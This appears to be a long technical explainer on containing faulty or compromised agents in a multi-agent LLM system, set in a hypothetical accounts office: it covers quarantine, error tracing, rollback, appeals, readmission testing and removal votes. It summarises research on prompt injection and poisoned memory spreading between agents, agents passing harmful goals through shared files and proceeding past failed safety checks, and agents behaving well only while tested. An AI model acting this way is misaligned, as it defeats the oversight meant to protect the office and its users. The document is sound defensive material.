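The standard lets clients support their feedback with proof of payment, although it does not cover payments themselves. Such proof makes false praise more expensive, but it shows only that money moved, not that the work was good. Two colluding agents could pass the same €10 back and forth and leave a good review each time. TrustGuard's signed transactions have the same limitation.

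Independent validation is better evidence. A validator might run the job again or check a cryptographic proof of how the agent carried it out. Ethereum specifies only the interface for requesting and recording such checks, so their value depends on who performs them and how. Proof that an agent ran a particular program would also not show that its decision was right, for example when it approved a disputed freight charge.

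Identities on the registry are also transferable. A dishonest buyer could therefore acquire an agent with an excellent record and exploit that record. Even after an honest sale, the old reviews might be a poor guide to how the new owner runs the agent.

If the accounts office hired an outside customs checker, the office could use the registry to confirm the agent's identity and look for validated work. It should give little weight to reviews that it can't connect to a completed job. The new checker could start with a low weight and review invoices alongside the office's own checkers, gaining weight only as the office confirms its verdicts.

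## Quarantining an agent and letting it back in

An agent with a low weight can still write to shared memory, message other agents and use its tools. Quarantine closes some or all of those routes while somebody examines the agent, and it can begin before anyone knows the cause. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from August 2026, lists measures such as revoking credentials, turning off automatic forwarding and rebuilding stored memory. These can stop an attack from spreading even when nobody fully understands what triggered it.

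### Degrees of quarantine

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hold messages for review | Verdicts that nobody has reviewed | Tools and notebook entries; a reviewer may also miss a fault |
| Block outgoing messages | All messages to other agents | Tools, notebook entries, and anything that misleads the agent |
| Block messages both ways | Messages from the agent and new instructions or false claims from its colleagues | Tools and notebook entries; colleagues also can't correct the agent |
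| Make memory read-only | New notebook entries | Old entries, which all agents can still read |
| Withdraw tools and credentials | Searches, file changes and payments | Messages, and actions already under way |
| Suspend the agent | All new work by the agent | Everything it has already written or sent |

An office can combine these measures according to the harm an agent could do. Checker 7 can't make payments, so the office could hold its verdicts and give it read-only access to the notebook. If a lead agent is faulty, the office should withdraw its payment credential first. Edge pruning, which cuts an agent's outgoing messages, would do little about a false notebook entry.

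Blocking one channel between a quarantined agent and other agents may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that researchers had given harmful goals. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some of the agents passed their goals to later agents through shared files. The office should therefore also restrict shared folders and the comment fields on invoices.

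The software that carries out the agent's actions has to enforce these limits, because an agent may not obey an instruction to stop. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 68 runs in which agents kept planning an unprotected action after learning that a required check had failed.

### The order of work

Suppose a monitor flags checker 7 on Tuesday morning and the office decides that the likely loss justifies the cost of quarantine. The work then has five steps:

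1. Stop further effects. Quarantine checker 7 and hold every unpaid invoice it approved.
2. Preserve the record. Save its conversation, instructions, model version and log of tool calls, along with a copy of the notebook.
3. Trace what checker 7 wrote, who read it and what they did next.
4. Repair the false entries and redo the decisions that relied on them.
5. Decide whether checker 7 returns, stays out or needs replacing.

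Stopping comes first because tracing takes time, and the lead agent could pay several bad invoices in the meantime. The office must save the record before it repairs anything, because deleting a false note also deletes evidence of where it came from. The decision about checker 7 comes last because the trace may lead to a different cause, such as a supplier's invoice with hidden instructions.

The office should save the whole conversation, not only the messages around the alarm. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 88 failed runs from one public collection and found that the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 37 of those runs, it entered before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive.

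### Errors that outlast the agent

Suppose checker 7 wrote in the notebook on Monday that a supplier is exempt from purchase orders. By Tuesday, checkers 2 and 5 have read the note, and checker 5 has repeated it in a message to checker 8. Suspending checker 7 leaves the note in the notebook and the claim in the other three checkers' conversations. Some of the invoices they approved because of it may be waiting for payment.

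To trace the damage, the office starts with the note and lists every agent that read it. It then lists everything those agents wrote afterwards and every agent that read any of that, and repeats this step until it finds no new readers. This works only if the system logs reads as well as writes.

The resulting list contains exposed agents, not necessarily faulty ones. Checker 2 may have read the note, searched the order database anyway and held the invoice. If the office quarantined every reader, a note that all ten checkers had read would leave none working. The office should instead recheck the exposed agents' verdicts against the database.

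After deleting the original note, the office also has to find copies in summaries, search indexes and saved prompts, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*. Even a complete deletion leaves the claim in the conversations of agents that have read it. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) therefore proposes a "semantic rollback", which removes a false premise from an agent's active context when the database returns to an earlier state. Retrying a failed task can also bring the error back. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), systems often save an agent's observations from a failed attempt, so each retry may read the same hostile text.

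*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates tracing and repair. It records each agent's state in each round, including its messages, memory and tool results, and gives every state a risk score. A trained model then searches outward from the riskiest states to find a connected group of suspicious ones. A further check decides which of these are harmful and whether each problem came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself.

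PropGuard treats a harmful state as a source if no other harmful state led to it. It repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a memory entry or requesting a tool result again, and then reruns the later steps that depended on them. In the example, it would correct checker 7's note and have checkers 2, 5 and 8 redo the affected invoices.

The table gives the attack success rate for groups of agents arranged in a chain.

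| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (CSQA) | 52.0% | 26.7% | 16.0% |
| Tool attacks (InjecAgent) | 44.0% | 26.7% | 6.3% |
| False documents (PoisonRAG) | 29.3% | 11.3% | 6.7% |

G-Safeguard isolates agents by pruning edges, so these results suggest that repair can work better than isolation. But the two systems also detect faults differently, so better detection could explain some or all of the difference. When Yan and colleagues scored whole tasks on the prompt injection test, both systems had the same success rate, 75.0%. They also trained PropGuard's exploring model on simulated attacks whose true paths they knew, and an office would rarely have such attacks to train on.

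Ordinary recovery may leave the error in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 34 of them, the agents or their software responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the whole error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents went wrong again in a slightly different way.

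These figures cannot show how often recovery succeeds, because the researchers selected only runs that failed. A language model did the annotation, and nobody measured its agreement with human readers.

### Rollback and its limits

Many agent systems periodically save their state as a checkpoint. Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint, and the agent continues from there. This can remove a false note from the agent's memory, but it can't undo effects outside the system, such as a €4,000 payment to a supplier.

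The office would have to ask for a refund or subtract the amount from the supplier's next invoice. Engineers call this compensation. It is a new action and may fail, particularly if the supplier is dishonest. Recovery is even less likely with some payment systems. For instance, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that nobody can reverse a finalised transaction on a public blockchain.

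Rollback can also cause new faults, because it doesn't reverse changes outside the checkpoint. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents' state. They tested five in 1,735 runs, restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Possible example in the accounts office | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
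| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's record that it checked an invoice returns, but the invoice file has changed | 67.2% |
| Parts of the restored state come from different times | A passed check returns beside an older, unchecked version of the invoice | 28.2% |
| The restored state no longer fits the outside world | A permission that the company withdrew yesterday becomes active again | 11.4% |
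| The agent repeats a step and gets a different result | A checker that held an invoice now approves it | 67.7% |
| The restored state has no record of an outside action | The lead agent has paid an invoice but still lists it as unpaid | 2.3% |

These percentages measure opportunities for harm, not actual losses, because Wu and colleagues counted a failure when the affected information could change the task's outcome. The last figure is probably too low for an accounts office, since few of the test tasks involved lasting actions in outside services.

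In a separate demonstration, an agent paid the same invoice twice. The first payment went through, but a later part of the same step failed before the system saved its progress. After a restore, the agent found an approved invoice with no record of payment and paid it again.

Recording the payment before making it doesn't solve this, because a system that fails between the two steps may never pay. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that sent payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the action came first, and in 93 when the record came first.

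The usual remedy is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The lead agent sends an identifier with each payment, and the payment service pays only once for each identifier. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent may word a request differently the second time. An identifier computed from the wording would then change, so the office should base it on the supplier and invoice number.

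Wu and colleagues also recommend transactions, which make linked changes succeed or fail together, and a record of outside actions that rollback does not erase. Before resuming, the office can compare the lead agent's list of unpaid invoices with the bank's records. Saved notes should give exact dates and versions, because "the current freight rule" may mean something different after a restore.

Saving an agent's files, memory and running programs in a single snapshot prevents some failures. The only tested system that did this never omitted or mismatched internal state, but it could still restore an agent whose assumptions about the outside world were out of date.

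The software must recheck permissions immediately before each action to avoid reviving an old permission. Ma and colleagues built a system that does this. They observed 97 violations in runs without enforcement and none in 576 runs with it. In scripted tests, the system also rejected all 112 actions that relied on outdated permission. It protects a sensitive action only if every route to that action passes through the same check.

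Even a perfectly restored agent may repeat its fault if the cause lies outside its own state. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. This fits the earlier finding that resetting only the flagged agent's step did not help in the detective game.

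Evidence that rollback works in practice is scarce. In their June 2026 survey, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The 27 include works that restore memory, unwind a half-finished task or reverse an outside action, so even fewer address the last, which is the hardest.

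### Keeping the work going

While checker 7 is quarantined, the other nine checkers can cover any ordinary invoices it handled by each taking on about 11% more work. But if its place on a three-checker panel is left empty, the panel will wrongly hold more sound invoices. Suppose each checker wrongly holds 5% of sound invoices, independently of the others, and the lead agent needs approval from at least two thirds of the panel. A panel of three would wrongly hold about 0.7% of sound invoices, because at least two checkers would have to make the mistake. A panel of two would wrongly hold about 9.8%, because either checker could block payment. The office should therefore assign a replacement to each affected panel.

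The remaining agents may also find ways around a missing check. Ma and colleagues made protective services, such as a scanner that inspects files before an upload, fail. In 41 of 249 such runs, the agent went ahead without the required protection, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. The agent still finished its task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so the result could look normal. If checker 7 was the only agent that verified customs codes, the lead agent should have to hold those invoices until somebody else can verify the codes.

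Checker 7's replacement needs information about unfinished work, but copying checker 7's conversation could also copy its fault. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that takes over another's requests, reasoning and pending action can start from unsafe content. In the simulated stock market, some models also kept drifting when they inherited a drifted agent's history. A safer handover contains the open invoices, the original documents and a short list of facts, each with a source the new checker can verify.

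This loses some useful knowledge. Checker 7 may have learned that one supplier always splits an order into two deliveries, without recording the source. Someone can look through the saved conversation for such claims and confirm them before passing them on. The office can reduce this loss by having at least two checkers handle each unusual kind of invoice and keeping confirmed facts outside any one agent's conversation.

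### Appealing a quarantine

Wrongful quarantines may be common, because even a good monitor's flags can be mostly false when drift is rare. If the office quarantined a checker after each flag from such a monitor, it should let the checker back in most of the time.

An appeal should start automatically, because a sound checker may lack information about why it was flagged and a deceptive one might produce a persuasive defense. A person who did not choose the alarm threshold should review the saved record within a fixed time, such as one working day. The reviewer should use evidence that the monitor did not, such as the order database if the monitor only compared the checker with other agents.

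If the reviewer finds no fault, the office should restore the checker's tools and former weight and remove any bad marks from the false flag. It should also add the case to the monitor's tests. Otherwise the same invoice layout or unusual specialty could trigger another quarantine. If the evidence is unclear, the checker can move to shadow work, in which it reviews invoices but its verdicts don't count.

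No one seems to have published a test of such an appeal procedure for agents, so the office should record how many quarantines it overturns and how long each appeal takes. If appeals usually took a week, sound agents would be out of service for too long, even if the office eventually cleared them all.

### Readmitting checker 7

Suppose the reviewer confirms that checker 7 approved invoices without purchase orders. The office first needs to find out why. It can run copies of the checker on the same invoices, with and without the old conversation, and with and without the false note. Each combination needs several runs because agents behave partly at random.

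If the copies go wrong only when they can read the note, the office needs to correct the note and any copies of it. If they go wrong only with the old conversation, checker 7 should start a new conversation. If they go wrong in every combination, the fault is probably in the instructions, the tools or the model, and restarting won't fix it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that containment is difficult without diagnosis, and that shared memory makes rollback harder.

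After the repair, the office tests checker 7 on old invoices whose correct verdicts it knows. These should include many without purchase orders, since that is where the checker failed. Suppose it makes no errors in *n* independent cases. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

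| Test cases with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

With one error in 300 cases, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the test cases are distinct and resemble the invoices the checker will receive. If checker 7 fails and the office changes the checker's instructions, the next test needs new cases, because the changes may have fixed only the errors the office already knew about. A deceptive agent could also recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

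Checker 7 then does shadow work on live invoices. It receives the same documents as the other checkers, but its verdicts go only to a log, and it can't write in the notebook. The office compares its verdicts with the order database, and a person judges the disputed ones.

Two weeks of shadow work might cover 200 invoices. If 2% of invoices have no purchase order, only about four will test for the original fault. With no errors on four cases, the exact upper bound on the error rate is still 53%. The office should therefore mix in test invoices without purchase orders and make sure nobody can pay them. The ordinary invoices are still useful because they may expose problems that the old cases don't include.

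If shadow work goes well, checker 7's verdicts can start to count again at a low weight. The office might begin at 0.25 and raise the weight by 0.25 after each set of 50 correct verdicts until it reaches 1. But checker 7's influence may not grow gradually. If the other two checkers on its panel each have a weight of 1, and payment still needs two thirds of the total weight, checker 7 can't change any decision until its own weight reaches 1. Until then, the lead agent pays if the other two both approve and doesn't pay if only one of them does, whatever checker 7's verdict is.

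In this example, the lower weights only extend the shadow period, and checker 7 gets all its influence back at once. The office can make the return more gradual by also limiting the value of the invoices on which checker 7's verdict counts. For instance, checker 7 could have full weight on invoices up to €100, then on those up to €1,000, before it returns to €4,000 invoices.

The office should repeat the tests a week and a month after checker 7 returns to full work, because a fault may come back once the checker starts reading new notes and messages. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues, distinguishes stopping a harmful event from repairing its cause. It found little research on whether repairs reach every copy of a fault, or on how agents behave after they resume learning. A new copy of checker 7 would need most of the same tests.

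## Removing an agent by vote: thresholds and wrongful removals

The office could let the agents vote on whether to remove one of them, instead of relying on a single monitor that could fail or be taken over by an attacker. An attacker who wants to keep checker 7 or remove checker 3 would then have to mislead several voters. A vote also lets the checkers act against a faulty lead agent, whose decisions the other agents' answers cannot outweigh.

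### What to settle before a vote

The office should set the voting rules before anyone makes an accusation. If checker 7 is accused, the office has to decide whether checker 7 can vote along with the other nine. It would presumably vote to stay. Under a two-thirds rule, removal would then take seven of ten votes, all from the other nine checkers. If checker 7 couldn't vote, removal would take only six of nine. Barring the accused makes removal easier, but colluding checkers could then accuse several sound ones at once to keep them from voting. The office can prevent this by barring each accused checker only from the vote on its own removal.

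The threshold for removing an agent should be a share of all eligible voters, not of the votes cast. If only three of nine voters respond, two mistaken votes would be a majority of those cast and could remove a checker that is working correctly.

Each voter should get the same saved record and vote before learning how the others voted. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who agree with each other mislead a correct model more effectively than they correct a mistaken one. It recommends treating peers' answers as claims to check against the evidence. Authority labels also made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether or not it was right, so the record shouldn't give the accuser a label such as "senior auditor".

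The agents that vote can be a different group from the agents they judge. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) separates workers, which produce answers, from evaluators, which score them. The design assumes an honest majority in each group, and its formula allows at most three faulty evaluators in a panel of nine.

### Nine independent voters

Suppose each of nine voters wrongly condemns a blameless colleague 10% of the time and rightly condemns a drifted one 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least *k* of *n* voters condemn the accused is

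Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from *k* to *n*

Here *p* is 0.10 for a blameless agent and 0.70 for a drifted one, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* voters from *n*.

| Votes needed | Blameless agent removed | Drifted agent removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 73% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 46% |

When removal requires five votes, the group is far less likely than a single voter to remove a sound checker or keep a drifted one. Requiring six votes cuts wrongful removals by a factor of 14, but raises a drifted checker's chance of surviving a vote from 10% to 27%. If seven votes are required, the drifted checker survives more often than not.

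The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compare thresholds with a loss that, for removals, becomes

loss = (1 − rightful removal rate) + κ × wrongful removal rate

κ is the number of blameless agents per drifted one, multiplied by the cost of a wrongful removal and divided by the cost of missing a drifted agent. Suppose the office votes on every checker every day, checkers drift on 1% of days, a wrongful removal costs €1,000 and a missed day of drift costs €4,000. Then κ is about 25, and the best threshold is five votes. If a wrongful removal costs €20,000 instead, the best threshold is six. If the office votes only on checkers that a monitor has flagged, and 15% of flags are correct, then with the original €1,000 cost κ falls to about 1.4 and the best threshold is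 four votes, which is less than a majority.

### Voters that make the same mistakes

If all nine voters run on one model and always make the same mistakes, they all vote the same way on whether to remove the accused agent. A blameless checker then faces a 10% chance of removal at every threshold, the same as with a single voter. Most groups probably fall between this and full independence. The middle row below assumes that all nine voters share one judgement in a fifth of cases and judge independently in the rest.

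| Voters | Blameless removed, 5 votes needed | Drifted removed, 5 votes needed | Blameless removed, 7 votes needed | Drifted removed, 7 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.09% | 90% | 0.0003% | 46% |
| Shared judgement in a fifth of cases | 2.1% | 86% | 2.0% | 51% |
| Always the same judgement | 10% | 70% | 10% | 70% |

Even this modest overlap makes wrongful removals 23 times as common, and a stricter threshold barely reduces them.

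The effect on costs is large because blameless checkers far outnumber drifted ones. In 1,000 checker-days, including ten days of drift, an office that never voted would lose €40,000. Daily votes with a threshold of five would cut the loss to about €5,000 with independent voters and €26,000 with the modest overlap. With nine clones, the loss would be €111,000, nearly all of it from wrongful removals, so the office would do better to hold no votes.

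Clones can still be useful as a second check. Suppose they vote only on checkers flagged by the earlier monitor, which catches 90% of drifting checker-days and flags 5% of other checker-days. If the clones' mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the cost falls to about €20,000.

Different models also share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

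effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of their errors may be reasonable disagreement, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which human readers had disagreed. Still, the panel did no better than its best member, and going from five judges to nine added only about 0.2 independent votes.

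*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Nine different models may therefore provide more independence than nine copies of one model, but much less than nine fully independent judges.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a program was correct. Repeated answers from one model contained nearly the same mistakes, so taking the majority of three gained almost nothing. For openly available models from different families, they estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the hidden scores behind the votes. This number is not directly comparable to Kohli's *r*, which is a different measure.

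They also show that correlated errors put a floor under the error rate of a majority vote, however many voters there are. If each voter is right with probability *p* and the correlation between hidden scores is ρ, the floor is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of the office's voters would wrongly remove about 4.9% of blameless checkers and miss about 25% of drifted ones.

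A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split one. This can happen if voters' judgements are more closely linked when the accused agent is blameless, for example because they have all read the same false note about it. The office should therefore check whether the voters relied on a shared source whenever all nine vote to remove an agent.

In Li and Hai's tests, simple majority voting produced an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by cost reduced the loss to 52.5, and also taking correlations into account reduced it to 50.8. An office that can't measure correlations would still gain most of the benefit by working out its costs. But none of these experiments asked models to judge a colleague's conduct, and checkers that share a notebook may be more closely correlated than models answering test questions.

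### Faulty voters and the Byzantine limit

Some voters may themselves be faulty. Suppose three of the nine collude, always voting to remove sound checkers and to keep drifted ones. With a threshold of five votes, a sound checker now has an 11% chance of removal, and a drifted one only 42%. Raising the threshold to six lowers these chances to 1.6% and 12%, which protects sound checkers but makes drifted ones much harder to remove.

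Voting is harder if no trusted program counts the votes and the agents have to work out the result by exchanging messages. A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things. Suppose agents A, B and C are deciding whether to act on A's accusation. A tells B to remove the accused, but C tells B that A told C to keep the accused. B can't tell whether A gave two different instructions or C is lying about what it heard. If A signed its messages, C could not forge one, and B could check the signatures.

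Without signatures, the group can be sure of reaching agreement only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

where *n* is the number of agents and *f* the number that may be Byzantine. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, trace this result to classical work on networks in which every agent can message every other. Exact agreement also takes at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages.

Ten checkers can tolerate three Byzantine ones. If three are faulty and the group wrongly removes a sound one, the remaining nine can tolerate only two, so the group can no longer guarantee agreement on later decisions. Removing a faulty checker instead would leave two faulty ones among nine, which is within the limit.

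The guarantee assumes that messages arrive on time, that recipients know who sent them, that no more than *f* agents are faulty, and that all the others follow the algorithm exactly. It ensures that these other agents reach the same decision, but not that the decision is correct, so ten agents can satisfy every condition and still agree to remove a checker that did nothing wrong.

The accounts office can avoid conflicting messages by having its own software collect and count the votes. A majority of sound voters is then enough, so the office needs only 2*f* + 1 agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also uses this lower number, but because it treats wrong answers from language models as crash faults, in which a machine stops working. This seems too optimistic, because a misled checker keeps voting, and one false notebook entry can mislead a whole clone group. The number of faulty voters can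 then jump from zero to nine in a morning, which no choice of *f* allows for.

### Whether language models reach agreement

A language model may not carry out a voting algorithm reliably. It may reply differently to the same messages, and a sound agent may make a mistake in one round and recover in the next. The classical theory sorts agents into those that follow the rules and those that don't, and such an agent fits neither group well.

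*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well models agree when nothing is at stake. Each agent started with a whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to agree on one of their starting numbers. A game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop. Of 600 games with no faulty agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

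Most failures happened because the agents never finished, not because they agreed on a corrupted value. A stalled removal vote would leave checker 7 at work, so the office needs a deadline after which a person decides. Telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present, as any removal vote implicitly does, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were present.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 sound agents on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and added Byzantine agents that pushed for very high or very low numbers. The sound agents often failed to agree even when the number of Byzantine agents was within the classical limit. Anand and Pappas then applied a classical filter that discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before each sound agent chooses its next number. With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly every game, and it worked even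 when it was set to discard six proposals from each end and there were only two or four Byzantine agents.

The office could use such a filter if voters rated their suspicion from 0 to 100. Suppose six sound voters rate checker 3 at 10, 10, 15, 15, 20 and 20, and three colluders rate it at 100. The average is 43. If the office discards the three highest and three lowest ratings, the average of the rest is 18. However, the attack in the experiment used extreme numbers, which are what the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker proposing values within the normal range could evade it.

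Other results look much more favourable. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents often exceed the classical limit, and that groups working on arithmetic problems coped with as many as six malicious agents out of seven. The theorem still holds, because it covers the worst possible attack on agents that may have only one another's messages to rely on. An agent that can do the arithmetic itself can ignore six wrong answers. Similarly, a voter that can search the order database depends much less on what other agents claim about checker 7.

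### Filtering answers without expelling anyone

Agents that can judge one another's answers may not need to expel anyone. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, which the 2026 programme of the machine learning conference ICML lists, proposes a method called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It then repeats four steps:

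1. It sends its answer to its neighbours, the agents it can exchange messages with.
2. It scores each answer it receives, using its own model.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to *F* of the lowest.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, or keeps the one it has.

If checker 3 wrongly discards checker 5's answer, the other checkers can still use it, and checker 3 will assess checker 5 afresh in the next round. Wrongly discarding an answer is therefore much less harmful than wrongly removing an agent. The method may routinely discard good answers, since it requires no evidence of a fault beyond a low score.

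The method requires that no sound agent have more than *F* faulty neighbours, and that the network be dense enough that discarding *F* answers can't split it into isolated groups. The paper expresses the second condition as (*F* + 1)-robustness, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Ten checkers that can all message one another meet this condition for *F* up to 4.

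These conditions ensure that an agent keeps some answers, and that these score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. They don't guarantee a right answer, because the scores come from the agent's own model, and a false but fluent answer can still score high enough to be kept.

The researchers tested groups of seven agents. Most groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that sent poor answers while claiming complete confidence. The baseline was the method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, which relies on agents' stated confidence. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds in fully connected groups.

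| Test and strong agents' model | Trusting stated confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest, GPT-5.6 Sol, three attackers and no weak agents | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

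Self-Anchored Consensus mostly prevented the attackers from doing damage. It improved the strong agents' results only on the 500 problems, and in the other tests they would have done slightly better without any discussion. The older method was also easy to beat, because the attackers lied about the number it relies on.

The paper's tests covered only groups of seven and nine agents, one type of attack, and single questions without tools. An overconfident faulty agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. Scoring and revising takes two model calls per agent in each round, so ten checkers running six rounds would make 130 calls for every invoice. Because the method filters only answers, checker 7 could still write in the notebook.

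### Spreading suspicion by gossip

Darabi, Naik and colleagues, in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, isolate suspect agents without a formal vote. Each agent collects signs of safe behaviour, unusual behaviour and known attacks from every colleague it deals with. Once it has enough evidence, it calculates a threat score between −1 and 1:

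threat = (weighted danger signs − weighted safe signs) / (weighted danger signs + weighted safe signs)

An agent stores its trust in each peer as a Beta reputation, which falls when that peer gets a high threat score. In an exchange called gossip, the agent periodically picks a random peer and moves its own trust scores towards that peer's, often halfway. Repeated exchanges spread the low trust score of a faulty agent until the others avoid it.

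In runs with GPT-4o and one malicious agent, the full system identified that agent 94% of the time, and the agent steered the group's decision 1.5% of the time. When agents relied only on their own dealings, these rates were 73% and 15.2%, and with no trust scores they were 18% and 65.4%. In a separate illustration with eight honest agents and two malicious ones, average trust in the honest agents rose above 0.9 within 15 rounds of gossip.

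The paper reports no false positive rate and does not specify how many reports are needed to confirm a threat. Both omissions matter because gossip spreads false suspicion as easily as accurate suspicion. If checker 5 trusts checker 3 at 0.9 and hears a score of 0 from a colluder, its trust in checker 3 drops to 0.45 after one exchange. A colluder that keeps sending a score of 0 to every checker will keep lowering their trust in checker 3, and only their direct dealings with checker 3 can raise it again. The averaging formula also gives a distrusted agent's report the same weight as any other.

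Darabi and colleagues leave collusion to future work. They also acknowledge that their trust scores accumulate evidence indefinitely, so the scores have the same weakness against drift as any Beta reputation without a forgetting factor.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting and gossip both fail if most agents believe the same falsehood. Suppose nine checkers rely on the false note about the exempt supplier, while checker 3 keeps holding that supplier's invoices. Checker 3 looks to the misled checkers like the one that has drifted, so assume that each of them votes to remove it 70% of the time, and that each of the other voters does so 10% of the time.

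| Misled voters out of nine | Chance of removing checker 3, 5 votes needed | Chance of removing checker 3, 6 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.006% |
| 4 | 13% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 90% | 73% |

The March 2026 study by Xie and colleagues suggests how quickly a group can move down this table. They define false consensus as a state in which the share of agents relying on an error passes a set level and stays above it for several rounds. In a simplified form of their model, an agent that hears the error from *k* colleagues adopts it in the next round with probability

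1 − (1 − β)^*k*

In Xie and colleagues' test of a decentralised group, the best fit for β, the chance that one misled agent persuades another in a given round, was 0.37. The model assumes that each agent's influence is independent, so four misled agents have an 84% chance. The fitted chance of an agent dropping the error again was only 2.5% per round. Xie and colleagues regard the model as a guide for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction.

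The wording of a false claim matters too. When the researchers presented a false claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it ended up in the final product in at least 77% of runs for five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% of runs for the sixth. An accusation against checker 3 that cites "company policy" might sway voters in the same way.

Xie and colleagues argue that delaying a correction increases the damage. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the agents had already produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. These figures show how much work the office would have to recheck. They would rise with any delay, so they aren't evidence that a late correction is less likely to succeed.

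One defence checks claims instead of counting how many agents support them. A program between the agents splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and returns them to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it checks uncertain claims against a knowledge base or passes them on marked as unverified. Across three frameworks, 88% to 93% of runs produced a usable result without the error, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 4.5 times as many tokens per successful run as self-review. In a test without blocking, only about 3% of runs avoided the error.

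The office could apply the same principle to removal votes. Before a vote on checker 3, a program would search the order database for the disputed invoices, find no orders and dismiss the case, however many checkers wanted to proceed. If the search doesn't settle the matter, the checkers could vote to quarantine the accused checker, and a person would decide whether to remove it.

A majority vote among a group's agents can't be relied on to stop an attack that more than half of them have joined.

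## How language-model agents vote on removing one another

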